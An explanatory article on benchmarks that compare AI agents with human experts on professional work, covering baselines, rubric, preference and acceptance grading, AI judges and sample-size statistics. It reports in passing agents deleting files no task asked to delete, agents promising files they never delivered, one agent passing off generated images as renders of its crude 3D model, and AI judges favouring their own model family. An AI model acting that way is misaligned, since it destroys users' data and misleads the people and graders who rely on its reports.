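# Human experts and AI agents on professional tasks: differences in score, speed and consistency

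## What is being compared when an AI agent is tested against a human expert?

Tests of AI agents against human experts compare the quality of their work on the same professional task and the time each took. The tasks come from investment banking, accounting, law, design, research and other fields where people spend hours at a computer producing a document. An *agent* here is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a spreadsheet. The *deliverable* is the finished work that goes to the graders, such as a spreadsheet or a memo. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them.

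Developers used to test language models mostly with exam questions, and a program compared the model's single answer to each question with a key. Models improved rapidly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) noted in *Remote Labor Index* that it remained unclear how far those gains carried over to paid work. Researchers had meanwhile begun to set tasks in which the model has to act, such as repairing real software or operating a desktop. They then moved on to whole pieces of paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws tasks from 44 occupations, the *Remote Labor Index* uses old freelance projects, and *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote from their own trades.

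*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark of financial modelling with five others that have long tasks. Three of these, Toolathlon, LongCLI-Bench and RE-Bench, cover tool use across applications, command-line programming and AI research engineering, respectively.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human hours, estimated | Average human hours, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
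| APEX-Agents | 480 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| GDPval (public part) | 220 | 7 | – |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 5 | – |
| LongCLI-Bench | 20 | – | over 17 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | – | 8 (a fixed limit) |
| FrontierFinance | 25 | 12.5 | 18.3 |

Comparisons between experts and agents tend to use fewer tasks as the tasks get longer, and only a handful for the longest, probably because long tasks take so much time to complete and grade. Experts needed more than 180 hours to complete ten of the FrontierFinance tasks, and grading took over 50 hours more.

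### One task, from brief to grade

One FrontierFinance brief concerns a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. The person or agent doing the task plays a vice president at a private equity firm that wants to buy the company at $210 a share, largely with borrowed money ($12 billion of senior loans and $6 billion of junior debt). The firm wants a single-sheet Excel model with a five-year forecast, a debt repayment schedule, and tables showing how the return changes with the price. It also wants a PowerPoint memo that an investment committee can absorb in 15 to 20 minutes. All historical figures must come from Electronic Arts' regulatory filings. Some instructions are detailed rules like those at real banks, such as blue font for typed-in numbers, black for formulas, and no constants inside forecast formulas. Others require judgment, because whoever does the task must choose the forecast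 assumptions and write down the reason for each.

A model on its own only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Krumdick and colleagues used a minimal harness with a desktop the model could control, a command line, and a short standing instruction to ask no questions, save all files and record any assumptions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model signals that the job is finished. The process took an average of 302 messages per task with GPT-5.4 and 196 with Claude Opus 4.6. Both models began by fetching data with short commands, then typically built a first version of the workbook in a single block of Python code hundreds of lines long. Opus 4.6 often opened the spreadsheet to look at it before finishing.

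Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent is a test of "the harness and the model working together". The score therefore reflects both, and the harness's contribution varies. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping and month-end work, a purpose-built harness moved the average score by only 1.2 percentage points. In GDPval, a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its own files raised its win rate, as graded by humans, by 5 percentage points.

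The work is graded against a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points that an expert writes in advance. For the buyout task, a financial model built on the wrong filing or fiscal year gets zero before any points are considered. Under one heading, a grader gives 50 points if every source is permitted and properly labelled, 20 if one label is imprecise, and 10 if several are ambiguous. The drops are steep because Krumdick and colleagues wanted the penalty to reflect how much human work it would take to fix the mistake. Grading took more than two and a half hours per task. The experts worked from the same brief and rubric as the agents, but different people graded them. A finance expert marked the human workbooks, while trained annotators marked the agents' and a finance analyst verified the scorecards. The annotators' scores correlated at 0.965 with the lead expert's, so using different graders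 probably had little effect on the ranking, although a high correlation does not rule out one grader being stricter throughout.

The *score gap* is the experts' average score minus the agent's on the same tasks, graded the same way. The *time gap* is the experts' completion time divided by the agent's. On the ten FrontierFinance tasks that humans graded, the experts averaged 77.2% in 18.3 hours and GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9% in 0.97 hours, a score gap of 6.3 points and a time gap of about 19 to 1. Neither gap includes the time someone would spend checking and repairing the agent's workbook.

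Both numbers also leave out the part of a job that comes before the brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found that in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets one fixed prompt and delivers one set of outputs, without the back-and-forth through which a client and a professional usually work out what the client wants.

### Four things that go by the name of "human baseline"

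Both gaps need a human figure to subtract from or divide by, and researchers get that figure in very different ways.

The most direct way to set a human baseline is to have experts do the tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR used timings of professionals who worked in the same environment as the agents. Their screens and audio were recorded to prevent cheating, and they were offered bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. From roughly 460 attempts, the study kept 286 successful ones, dropping failures and attempts that broke the rules or belonged to other tasks. Its human times are therefore mostly those of people who succeeded. This kind of baseline supports claims about gaps in both score and speed, for people like those tested and under the conditions they worked in.

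Those conditions vary widely. The FrontierFinance experts were unpaid volunteers with two to five years of experience, and they worked without their usual plug-ins. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build an AI agent for a business user, the human participants could use an AI coding assistant, so the "human" score is partly an AI score. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in experimental research, paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, then used the best human attempt at each task as the expert baseline. That choice of baseline alone can reverse a result. If two experts score 60 and 80, an agent that scores 75 beats their average but loses to the better expert.

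Asking an expert how long a task *would* take is much cheaper than paying one to do it. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) puts the manual time for a revenue workpaper at 8 to 12 hours, against a median of 10 minutes for the agents, a time gap of between 48 to 1 and 72 to 1. (The agents' revenue workpapers passed the strict check 7.58% of the time, so most of those runs did not produce a correct one.) Estimates can be too low or too high. In FrontierFinance the estimate was 12.5 hours and the experts took 18.3, so using the estimate would have given a time gap of 13 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. For 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks, the estimate was 1.70 hours and the actual time 1.37. An estimate is good enough for the rough size of a time gap, but it can't be used to measure the score gap. Estimated and actual times are also easy to confuse. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval's seven-hour average as the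 time of experts who completed the tasks, whereas Patwardhan and colleagues say that experts rated the time to complete and refer to an "average estimated completion time".

In other benchmarks, the human contribution is work that already exists. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers $41 on average for samples of past projects. Each sample came with the brief, the input files and the hours the freelancer reported spending (mean 28.9, median 11.5). Evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. GDPval's graders rank the agent's deliverable against the expert's without being told which is which. This type of comparison can show whether an agent matched one particular deliverable. It measures relative quality, not absolute quality or money saved, as *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) cautions about its own comparisons of this type.

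The old deliverable may also not be very good. *FinProBench* (2026) scored human deliverables on finance tasks under the same rubric as the agents, and they averaged 73.7 points out of 100. Three agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3, with confidence intervals that overlap the human one. Assuming the human deliverables deserved full marks would have put the gap at about 30 points instead of the measured 3.4 to 4.1.

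The fourth baseline is the unmeasured assumption that a competent human would score 100%. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks also wrote a "gold output" for each one and checked that it met every criterion, so every task has an answer with a perfect score. A reader who learns that the best agent in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, fully completed 24.0% of the tasks will easily assume that a professional would complete them all. But a gold output shows only that the task has a solution and that the rubric recognises it, not how far agents are behind people. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) makes this distinction. It graded the published conclusions of medical reviews, some of which take over two years to produce, and called their score of 0.95 out of 1 an "upper-bound reference rather than a human performance baseline".

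*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) shows that human experts can score far below 100% on a benchmark's tasks. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents and APEX-Accounting, hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience to do simplified versions of four accounting tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. The people who wrote the tasks had guessed that a junior accountant would score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Barton's explanation is that the writers had repeatedly made the tasks harder to trip up AI models, adding realistic but well-hidden requirements that build on one another, so that overlooking one number could ruin the whole score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company whose books they were closing. These two conditions make 37% a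 poor estimate of how accountants do at work, but they don't justify assuming that an expert would score 100% on the tasks.

### Three meanings of "variable quality"

An agent's average score also doesn't show its *between-task variation*, the spread of its scores from one task to another. For example, two agents could each average 70% on ten tasks, and so have the same score gap to any group of experts, but differ widely in consistency. The steady agent scores between 68 and 72 on every task, while the erratic one scores 95, 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 35. A client who accepts work scoring at least 65 would accept all ten of the steady agent's deliverables and six of the erratic agent's. If the minimum were 80, the client would accept none of the steady agent's deliverables and five of the erratic agent's. Steadiness therefore helps only when the agent's usual score is above the client's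 minimum.

*Run-to-run variation* is how much an agent's score varies when it repeats the same task. Suppose the erratic agent's 35 came from a merger model. If it scores about 35 on merger models every time, a firm can give those to a person and use the agent for the rest. If the next attempt could just as easily score 90, assigning tasks by type won't help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes average success rates because they don't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often.

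A table with one score per task cannot separate the two kinds of variation, because the variances add up:

total variance of scores = variance of the tasks' true averages + average variance between repeats of a task

For the erratic agent, the total variance is 460, which is a standard deviation of about 21 points. Vidgen and colleagues ran every APEX-Agents task eight times with each agent and found a mean standard deviation of 0.14 between repeats, or 14 points on a scale of 100. If the erratic agent's repeats varied by that much on every task, 196 of the 460 would come from chance, and the real differences between its strong and weak tasks would be smaller than the differences in its scores. The 14-point figure should be applied to other benchmarks with care, because an APEX-Agents task has only about four criteria and a single one can move the score by 25 points.

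The remaining sense concerns how severe the failures are. A buyout model can score 35 because the memo is missing, which anyone will notice, or because a wrong debt figure is used throughout a workbook that looks finished. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a harmless formatting error with the deletion of files. In APEX-Agents, agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs (0.12%), although no task asked for a deletion. Failures that rare barely change any average, however valuable the files were. For the same reason, Rabanser and colleagues report severity separately from their overall reliability score.

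## How do benchmarks turn the work into scores, and how does the method change the gap?

The score gap between human experts and AI agents depends partly on how the finished work is scored. In benchmarks of professional work, graders mostly award points on a rubric, choose between the agent's work and a human's without knowing which is which, or judge whether a client would accept the work.

With a rubric, the grader awards points for each criterion on the expert's list and divides the total by the maximum. The agent's score is its average over all tasks. Unfinished work earns partial credit, and a serious fault loses only the points that the rubric's author assigned to it.

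With blind preference, the grader reads the brief, compares two unlabelled deliverables, and either picks the better one or calls a tie. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons the agent wins, regardless of margin, and many published figures add ties to the wins.

In acceptance grading, the grader decides whether the client would use or pay for the work as it stands. The *acceptance rate* is the share of deliverables that pass. A deliverable fails if it has one serious enough fault, however good the rest is.

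Here is an invented example in which an agent and a group of professionals each do the same five jobs.

| Job | Agent's rubric score | Human's rubric score | Grader prefers | Why the client refuses the agent's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget workbook | 85 | 90 | human | totals are typed in and don't update |
| Market report | 70 | 60 | agent | two of the cited sources don't exist |
| Product video | 65 | 80 | human | it stops halfway |
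| Slide deck | 60 | 55 | agent | text runs off three slides |
| Floor plan | 45 | 75 | human | a wall is in the wrong place |

The agent averages 65% and the humans 72%, a score gap of 7 points. The agent's win rate is 40% and its acceptance rate is zero. If the client would accept the human workbook, video and floor plan but not the human report or slide deck, the humans' acceptance rate is 60%, and the gap in acceptance rate is 60 points. Both of the agent's wins were against human work that the client would also have refused, which is possible because a client can prefer one of two deliverables even when both are unusable. Conversely, an agent whose work was always usable but always slightly worse than the human's would have an acceptance rate of 100% and a win rate of zero.

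Real results can diverge in the same way. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tests written advice on European business decisions. The best model scored close to human experts on a five-point rubric (4.14 against 4.33), but far behind them on a pass-or-fail rule that also required 60% of a checklist (56.9% against 92.4%). However, the experts answered only 33 of the 413 questions.

### GDPval: choosing between two deliverables

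To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They classed an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its duties were done on a computer, giving more weight to frequent and important duties. From each sector, they then chose the digital occupations with the highest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

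Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. Each task pairs a request with a deliverable made by a professional, and about two-thirds of the requests come with reference files. Brand and Burnham's examples include a price quote for medical equipment in Excel, a private investigator's report on an insurance claim, and an email answering a question about a retirement savings plan. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and reviewers checked each one at least three times. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, and based the win rates it published at launch on those.

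The graders were other experts from the same occupation. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour. Even without labels, graders could sometimes guess where a deliverable came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from September 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues described this as "just over half" of the tasks in the first version of their paper, and later corrected it to "just under half". An agent exactly as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50% on this measure, because ties count in the agent's favour.

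A win could come from better content or from better presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions. GPT-5 often lost because of how its files looked. More than half of its PDFs had stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its files, the squares disappeared and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file and then did not deliver it.

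The experts also often disagreed with one another. Agreement between two graders averaged 71%, measured as 1 minus the difference between their grades, where a win for the agent counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Random disagreement pulls a win rate towards 50%, because a grader who chose by coin toss would give even a terrible agent a win half the time. This barely changes a score of 47.6%, but it makes weak agents look better than they are and strong ones look worse.

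By February 13, 2026, the top score had reached 74%, counting both wins and ties. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with human experts, tied 14% and lost the other 26%. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, won 50% and tied 21%. The two models are therefore ten points apart on wins alone but three points apart on wins plus ties. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties because some tasks may leave little room to improve on the human's work.

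Later models are often scored instead on GDPval-AA, a version that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs on the 220 public tasks. An AI model compares the agents' deliverables with each other, and the results are used to calculate Elo scores. In this system, which comes from chess, the difference between two players' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, reports a score of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on the second version of GDPval-AA, over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. But as Brand and Burnham point out, GDPval-AA doesn't include the human deliverables, so its scores can't be converted into a gap between agents and experts.

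### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

The 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index are mostly jobs that freelancers on Upwork had already done for clients. The median price was $200, and the median time was about 11.5 hours. One of the public projects is a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of its features, and another is an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for a given set of instruments. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to a client or a team, and work that evaluators could not easily inspect on a website, such as back-end software. These exclusions tilt the set towards design, video, audio and 3D models.

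They tried grading with a rubric for each project and found that a design could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards. Instead, an evaluator now reads the brief, examines the freelancer's deliverable and the agent's, and chooses one of three grades:

1. The agent's version satisfies the brief less well or is much worse, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
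2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version, and the client would accept it.
3. The client would accept it, and it is better than the freelancer's.

Three evaluators grade each deliverable, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues call the share graded 2 or 3 the automation rate, which is the acceptance rate as the term is used here. Unlike GDPval's graders, these evaluators know which version is human, which could bias them against the agent. The rule is also a little stricter than acceptance alone, because the agent has to match a particular freelancer. A second freelancer of equal skill would presumably fall short of the first on some projects, so an agent would not need 100% to equal a typical freelancer.

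The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost every deliverable failed. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable marked as a success, which is better evidence that those deliverables deserved to pass. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, much less than in GDPval or FrontierFinance. That is probably long enough to notice that a video is cut short, but finding a subtle error in polished work may take longer. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' deliverables become more complex.

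When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had six projects accepted, or 2.5%. GPT-5 reached 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The projects Manus completed were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

The evaluators' written comments show why the rest failed. Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files 14.8%. Many deliverables had several of these problems. One agent made an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. Scale AI, which created the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, describes a jewellery project in which the agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a client's ring. The agent ignored the client's picture and generated two new rings that did not match each other. The few successes were mostly in audio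 editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

Newer models have a much higher acceptance rate. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from a previous best of 4.17%. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported an initial figure of 16.1% for Fable 5.) However, the Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables and says none would be accepted as finished work. One of them, a ring, looks far better than earlier attempts but has crudely rounded prongs.

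Scores rose because of changes to the harness as well as better models. The first agents had one hour per project and little preinstalled software. The July agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. According to Brand and Burnham, some of these upgrades were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%. Extra time and software alone therefore did not produce scores like Fable 5's. But no published test separates the effect of the critic from that of the newer models.

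### Why GPT-5 could score 39% on one benchmark and 1.7% on the other

At launch, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an acceptance rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Evidence from GDPval suggests that beating a human in a blind comparison is harder than satisfying a client, so this difference in grading probably doesn't explain the gap between the two scores.

Patwardhan and colleagues had additional experts rate deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version to the human's. The rest, about half, were "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so deliverables that lost and were unusable made up at most about 18% of the total (29% of 61%). The experts did not rate the deliverables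 with which GPT-5 won, and some of those may also have been unusable, like the agent's market report in the invented example. Still, GPT-5 would probably have scored well above 39% on GDPval if its work had only needed to be usable, which would have made the contrast with the Remote Labor Index even larger.

The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval tasks mostly end in text or an Office file, which agents can produce by writing text and code. Remote Labor Index projects mostly end in visual or audio work, which the agent has to check by looking or listening. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that could not verify their own work in architecture, games and web development. The projects that agents completed included report writing and code for charts, which could also appear in GDPval.

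Brand and Burnham also mention that the freelance projects take people longer, but this probably matters less. Although GPT-5 and the other models in GDPval had their highest win rates on tasks of under two hours, the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects take people longer. Agents still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, yet they can do in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

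Both scores can be accurate because they measure different kinds of work, and neither is a good estimate for the other kind. GDPval shows that GPT-5 could often write a memo or build a spreadsheet about as well as an experienced professional, while the Remote Labor Index shows that it could almost never replace a freelance animator or product designer.

### How accurate are AI judges?

Expert grading is slow and expensive. In EuroExec, assessing six answers to one question took about five hours, and the whole study took more than 4,000 hours. Many benchmarks therefore use an *AI judge*, a model that grades deliverables in place of a human. The judge's errors directly affect the score gap.

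Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a detailed rubric helps. Their judge for FrontierFinance was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with tools for reading spreadsheets and looking up company filings. They first gave it a rough scale from 0 to 100, written by someone without financial expertise, and its grades had a correlation of only 0.20 with the human ones. When it had the experts' rubric, one category at a time, the correlation rose to about 0.63. (With a better short prompt, the improvement might have been smaller.)

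A judge's scores can correlate better with human scores and still be too high, as the FrontierFinance judge's were even with the rubric. The judge gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% over all 25 tasks, while human graders gave GPT-5.4 70.9% on ten of them. Some of that difference could come from the other 15 tasks being easier, but Krumdick and colleagues also compared scores by type of financial model and found that the judge consistently scored the agents higher than the human graders did.

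When people graded both, GPT-5.4 scored six points below the human experts. The judge gave GPT-5.4 87.5%, which would put it ten points above the experts' human-graded 77.2%. Krumdick and colleagues also found signs that the judge favoured its own model's work, so they left Sonnet 4.6 out of one analysis.

GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader's agreement with experts was lower for work by strong OpenAI models, where a bias towards its own model family would most distort the scores. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts for grading. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, for instance because the grader had no internet access or could not run the required programming language.

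The Remote Labor Index shows that an automated judge can become too lenient as models improve. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Center set the threshold so that the judge's acceptance rate on four older models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge accepted more than twice as many deliverables as people did. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

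GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom redesign suggests a reason. The brief called for a 3D model and realistic pictures rendered from it, but GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model and made the attractive picture with an image generator. The judge can discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The judge had less trouble with older AI models, probably because their failures were visible without opening any files.

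EuroExec is the exception to the pattern of generous judges. Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade the answers of all six models, none of which came from DeepSeek. On the rubric, the judge overrated the three strongest models and underrated the three weakest. On the checklist, it graded all six more strictly than the human graders did.

| Benchmark and measure | Model graded | Human graders | AI judge |
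|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierFinance, rubric (10 tasks for humans, 25 for the judge) | GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 87.5% |
| FrontierFinance, same | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| Remote Labor Index, acceptance | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Remote Labor Index, acceptance | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |
| EuroExec, rubric from 1 to 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| EuroExec, rubric from 1 to 5 | Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 |
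| EuroExec, checklist | Claude Fable 5 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| EuroExec, checklist | Mistral Large | 37.8% | 27.2% |

Arnal and colleagues also found that the judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders put the answers in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. On the rubric, tau was 0.48 between the judge and an individual expert but only 0.35 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the judge spreading its scores further apart, and reject the conclusion that it is the better grader. A simpler explanation may be that the judge is more consistent than the experts. A grader with steady standards tends to agree with each of two erratic graders more than those two agree with each other, even if its scores are much too high. The study tested only one judge,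 so it does not show whether others make the same errors.

Together, these tests support using AI judges to rank agents, with some caution when the judge and an agent come from the same developer. They support using a judge's raw scores to measure the gap between agents and human experts only if the same judge has also graded the experts' work and makes similar errors on both.

### Epoch AI's criticism

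The most thorough criticism of these benchmarks is Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review for the research group Epoch AI, which covers GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They consider all three useful and expect higher scores to go with more useful agents. Their main objection is that the tasks are too self-contained to show much about whole jobs. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index involve no conversation with a client and give the agent exactly the files it needs, whereas an office worker has to find those files among many others and keep the company's policies in mind. APEX-Agents does include irrelevant files and half-finished projects, but its creators made them up, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how realistic they are. They think even a perfect score would mean that professionals spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, not that agents have replaced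 them.

Patwardhan and colleagues had already largely conceded this point. They list the fixed, fully specified prompt as a limitation, and they tested GPT-5 on prompts cut to 42% of their original length, which no longer explained where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. They tried the short prompts only on GPT-5, so we don't know how much worse a human expert would have done with them. The objection is weaker for the Remote Labor Index because, as Brand and Burnham accept, freelancers normally work with less context than employees do.

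Brand and Burnham also doubt that the graders judge as customers would. The instructions for the Remote Labor Index ask evaluators to think like a reasonable client, but Brand and Burnham found little about how either benchmark keeps its experts from judging by appearance. Web access causes a smaller problem in GDPval. About 5% of its tasks, such as forecasting the energy market for the first half of 2025, are set at a time that has since passed, so an agent can look up what happened.

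Another complaint is that the harnesses may have held the agents back. Popular programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that the Remote Labor Index used, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update addresses much of this complaint with a longer time limit, extra software and standard coding harnesses, although it does not mention the review. The agents still work on Linux with substitutes such as GIMP and FreeCAD, so Fable 5 might exceed its 15.8% acceptance rate with the tools that freelancers use.

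## What does a comparison look like task by task?

FrontierFinance, the source of the Electronic Arts task, is one of the few benchmarks in which experts and agents did the same long tasks and people graded the work of both. Krumdick and colleagues published it in April 2026. Each of its 25 tasks asks for a complete financial model, a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's results and uses the forecast to answer a question, such as how much the company is worth. Experts and agents start with an empty workbook and collect the historical figures from regulatory filings.

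There are five kinds of model, and five tasks of each kind.

| Kind of model | What it works out | Companies or deals |
|---|---|---|
| Three-statement | how a company's income, balance sheet and cash flow will develop, with a change in one carried through to the others | Enerpac, Merck, Rackspace, NextEra Energy, Dine Brands |
| Discounted cash flow | what a company is worth today, given a forecast of the cash it will generate | AutoZone, Deere, Thor Industries, Acuity, Scholastic |
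| Leveraged buyout | what return an investor would make by buying a company largely with borrowed money | Electronic Arts, Walgreens, Dayforce, Smartsheet, Rover |
| Merger | whether buying another company would raise or lower the buyer's earnings per share | Cisco and Splunk, Johnson & Johnson and Shockwave, AMETEK and FARO, AbbVie and ImmunoGen, Verizon and Frontier |
| Lender | whether a company could keep up its debt payments, including in bad years | Carnival, HCA, Southwest Airlines, Dollar General, MGM |

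These workbooks are hard to build because almost every number depends on others. In a buyout model, the interest bill depends on how much debt is left, the debt depends on how much spare cash went into repaying it, and the spare cash depends on the interest bill. A correct workbook lets Excel recalculate this loop until the numbers settle, and has a switch that turns the loop off. If someone types in a plausible interest figure instead, the workbook looks right but gives wrong answers as soon as the debt changes.

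Finance professionals did two tasks of each kind, ten in all. None of them had helped to build the benchmark or seen the tasks before. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same ten tasks, and people graded all thirty results. (The agents also did the other 15 tasks, but only an AI judge graded those.)

### The results on the ten shared tasks

| | Experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
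| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Standard deviation across tasks, in points | about 6 | about 9 | about 15 |
| Workbooks that needed rebuilding | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average score gap to the experts, in points | – | 6.3 | 15.4 |
| 95% interval for that gap | – | −1.6 to 14.1 | 4.7 to 26.0 |

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. The experts' scores varied least and Opus 4.6's varied most. A workbook needs rebuilding if starting again would be quicker than fixing it, so a firm using Opus 4.6 would have had to start again on more than half of the tasks.

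The gap between GPT-5.4 and the expert varied widely by task. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the expert on three of the ten tasks and trailed by 28 points on another. Excluding that task reduces its average deficit from 6.3 points to about 3.9.

The hours vary even more. The experts took between 6.5 and 35 hours per task, and GPT-5.4 took about one hour on average. The experts needed between about 5 and 69 times as long as the agents, so the average ratio of 19 to 1 is a poor guide to any single task. The lender models took the experts only 6.5 to 7.5 hours, while the other eight tasks must have averaged about 21. Krumdick and colleagues attribute the shorter times partly to the analysts having just built the buyout models, which use similar forecasting logic. An agent that starts every task afresh doesn't get this benefit from practice.

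The buyout rubric gives a zero for using the wrong filing or fiscal year, but none of the thirty scores can have been zero. Opus 4.6's ten scores averaged 61.8 with a standard deviation of about 15, and a single zero would have pushed the standard deviation above 20. A zero would be even more conspicuous among the scores of GPT-5.4 or the experts. So either every buyout workbook used the right filings and periods, or the published scores don't apply the penalty.

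### Could the gap be luck?

Ten tasks is a small sample, and a different ten might have given a different gap. The usual way to check is to subtract the agent's score from the expert's on each task and look at how much the ten differences vary. If *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* the number of tasks, then

95% interval = average difference ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

where *t* is 2.26 for ten tasks. For GPT-5.4, *s* is about 11 points. Dividing by √10 gives about 3.5, and multiplying by 2.26 gives a margin of nearly 8 points on either side of 6.3. The interval runs from about −1.6 to 14.1. The data therefore fit a GPT-5.4 that is slightly better than the experts, and they also fit one that is 14 points worse. If the two were equally good on average, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would still turn up about one time in ten.

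The result doesn't hinge on the task with the 28-point loss. Without it, the gap shrinks to 3.9 points but the differences also vary less, and the interval becomes about −2.5 to 10.3. (There is no good reason to leave that task out, of course. A firm that uses an agent gets the bad workbooks along with the good ones.)

For Opus 4.6, the differences vary more, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, but the gap is large enough that the interval, 4.7 to 26.0, still excludes zero. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the experts did better than Opus 4.6, though how much better is very uncertain.

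Comparing scores task by task normally narrows the interval, because some tasks are hard for everyone and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. For GPT-5.4 it made almost no difference. If two sets of scores are uncorrelated, the variance of their differences is the sum of their variances, which here is about 6² + 9² = 117. The actual variance is about 120, so the experts and GPT-5.4 do not seem to have done badly on the same tasks. With only ten tasks, though, a moderate correlation in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

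### How many tasks would be enough?

A common standard is that a study should have an 80% chance of detecting the gap if the gap is real. The number of tasks this takes is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / gap)²

The 1.96 comes from using a 95% interval and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With *s* at 11 and a gap of 6.3, the formula gives 24 tasks, and a correction for small samples adds about two more, so about 25 tasks would be needed. With ten tasks, the chance of detecting a real gap of this size was only a little over a third. Detecting a gap of three points would require experts to do over 100 tasks.

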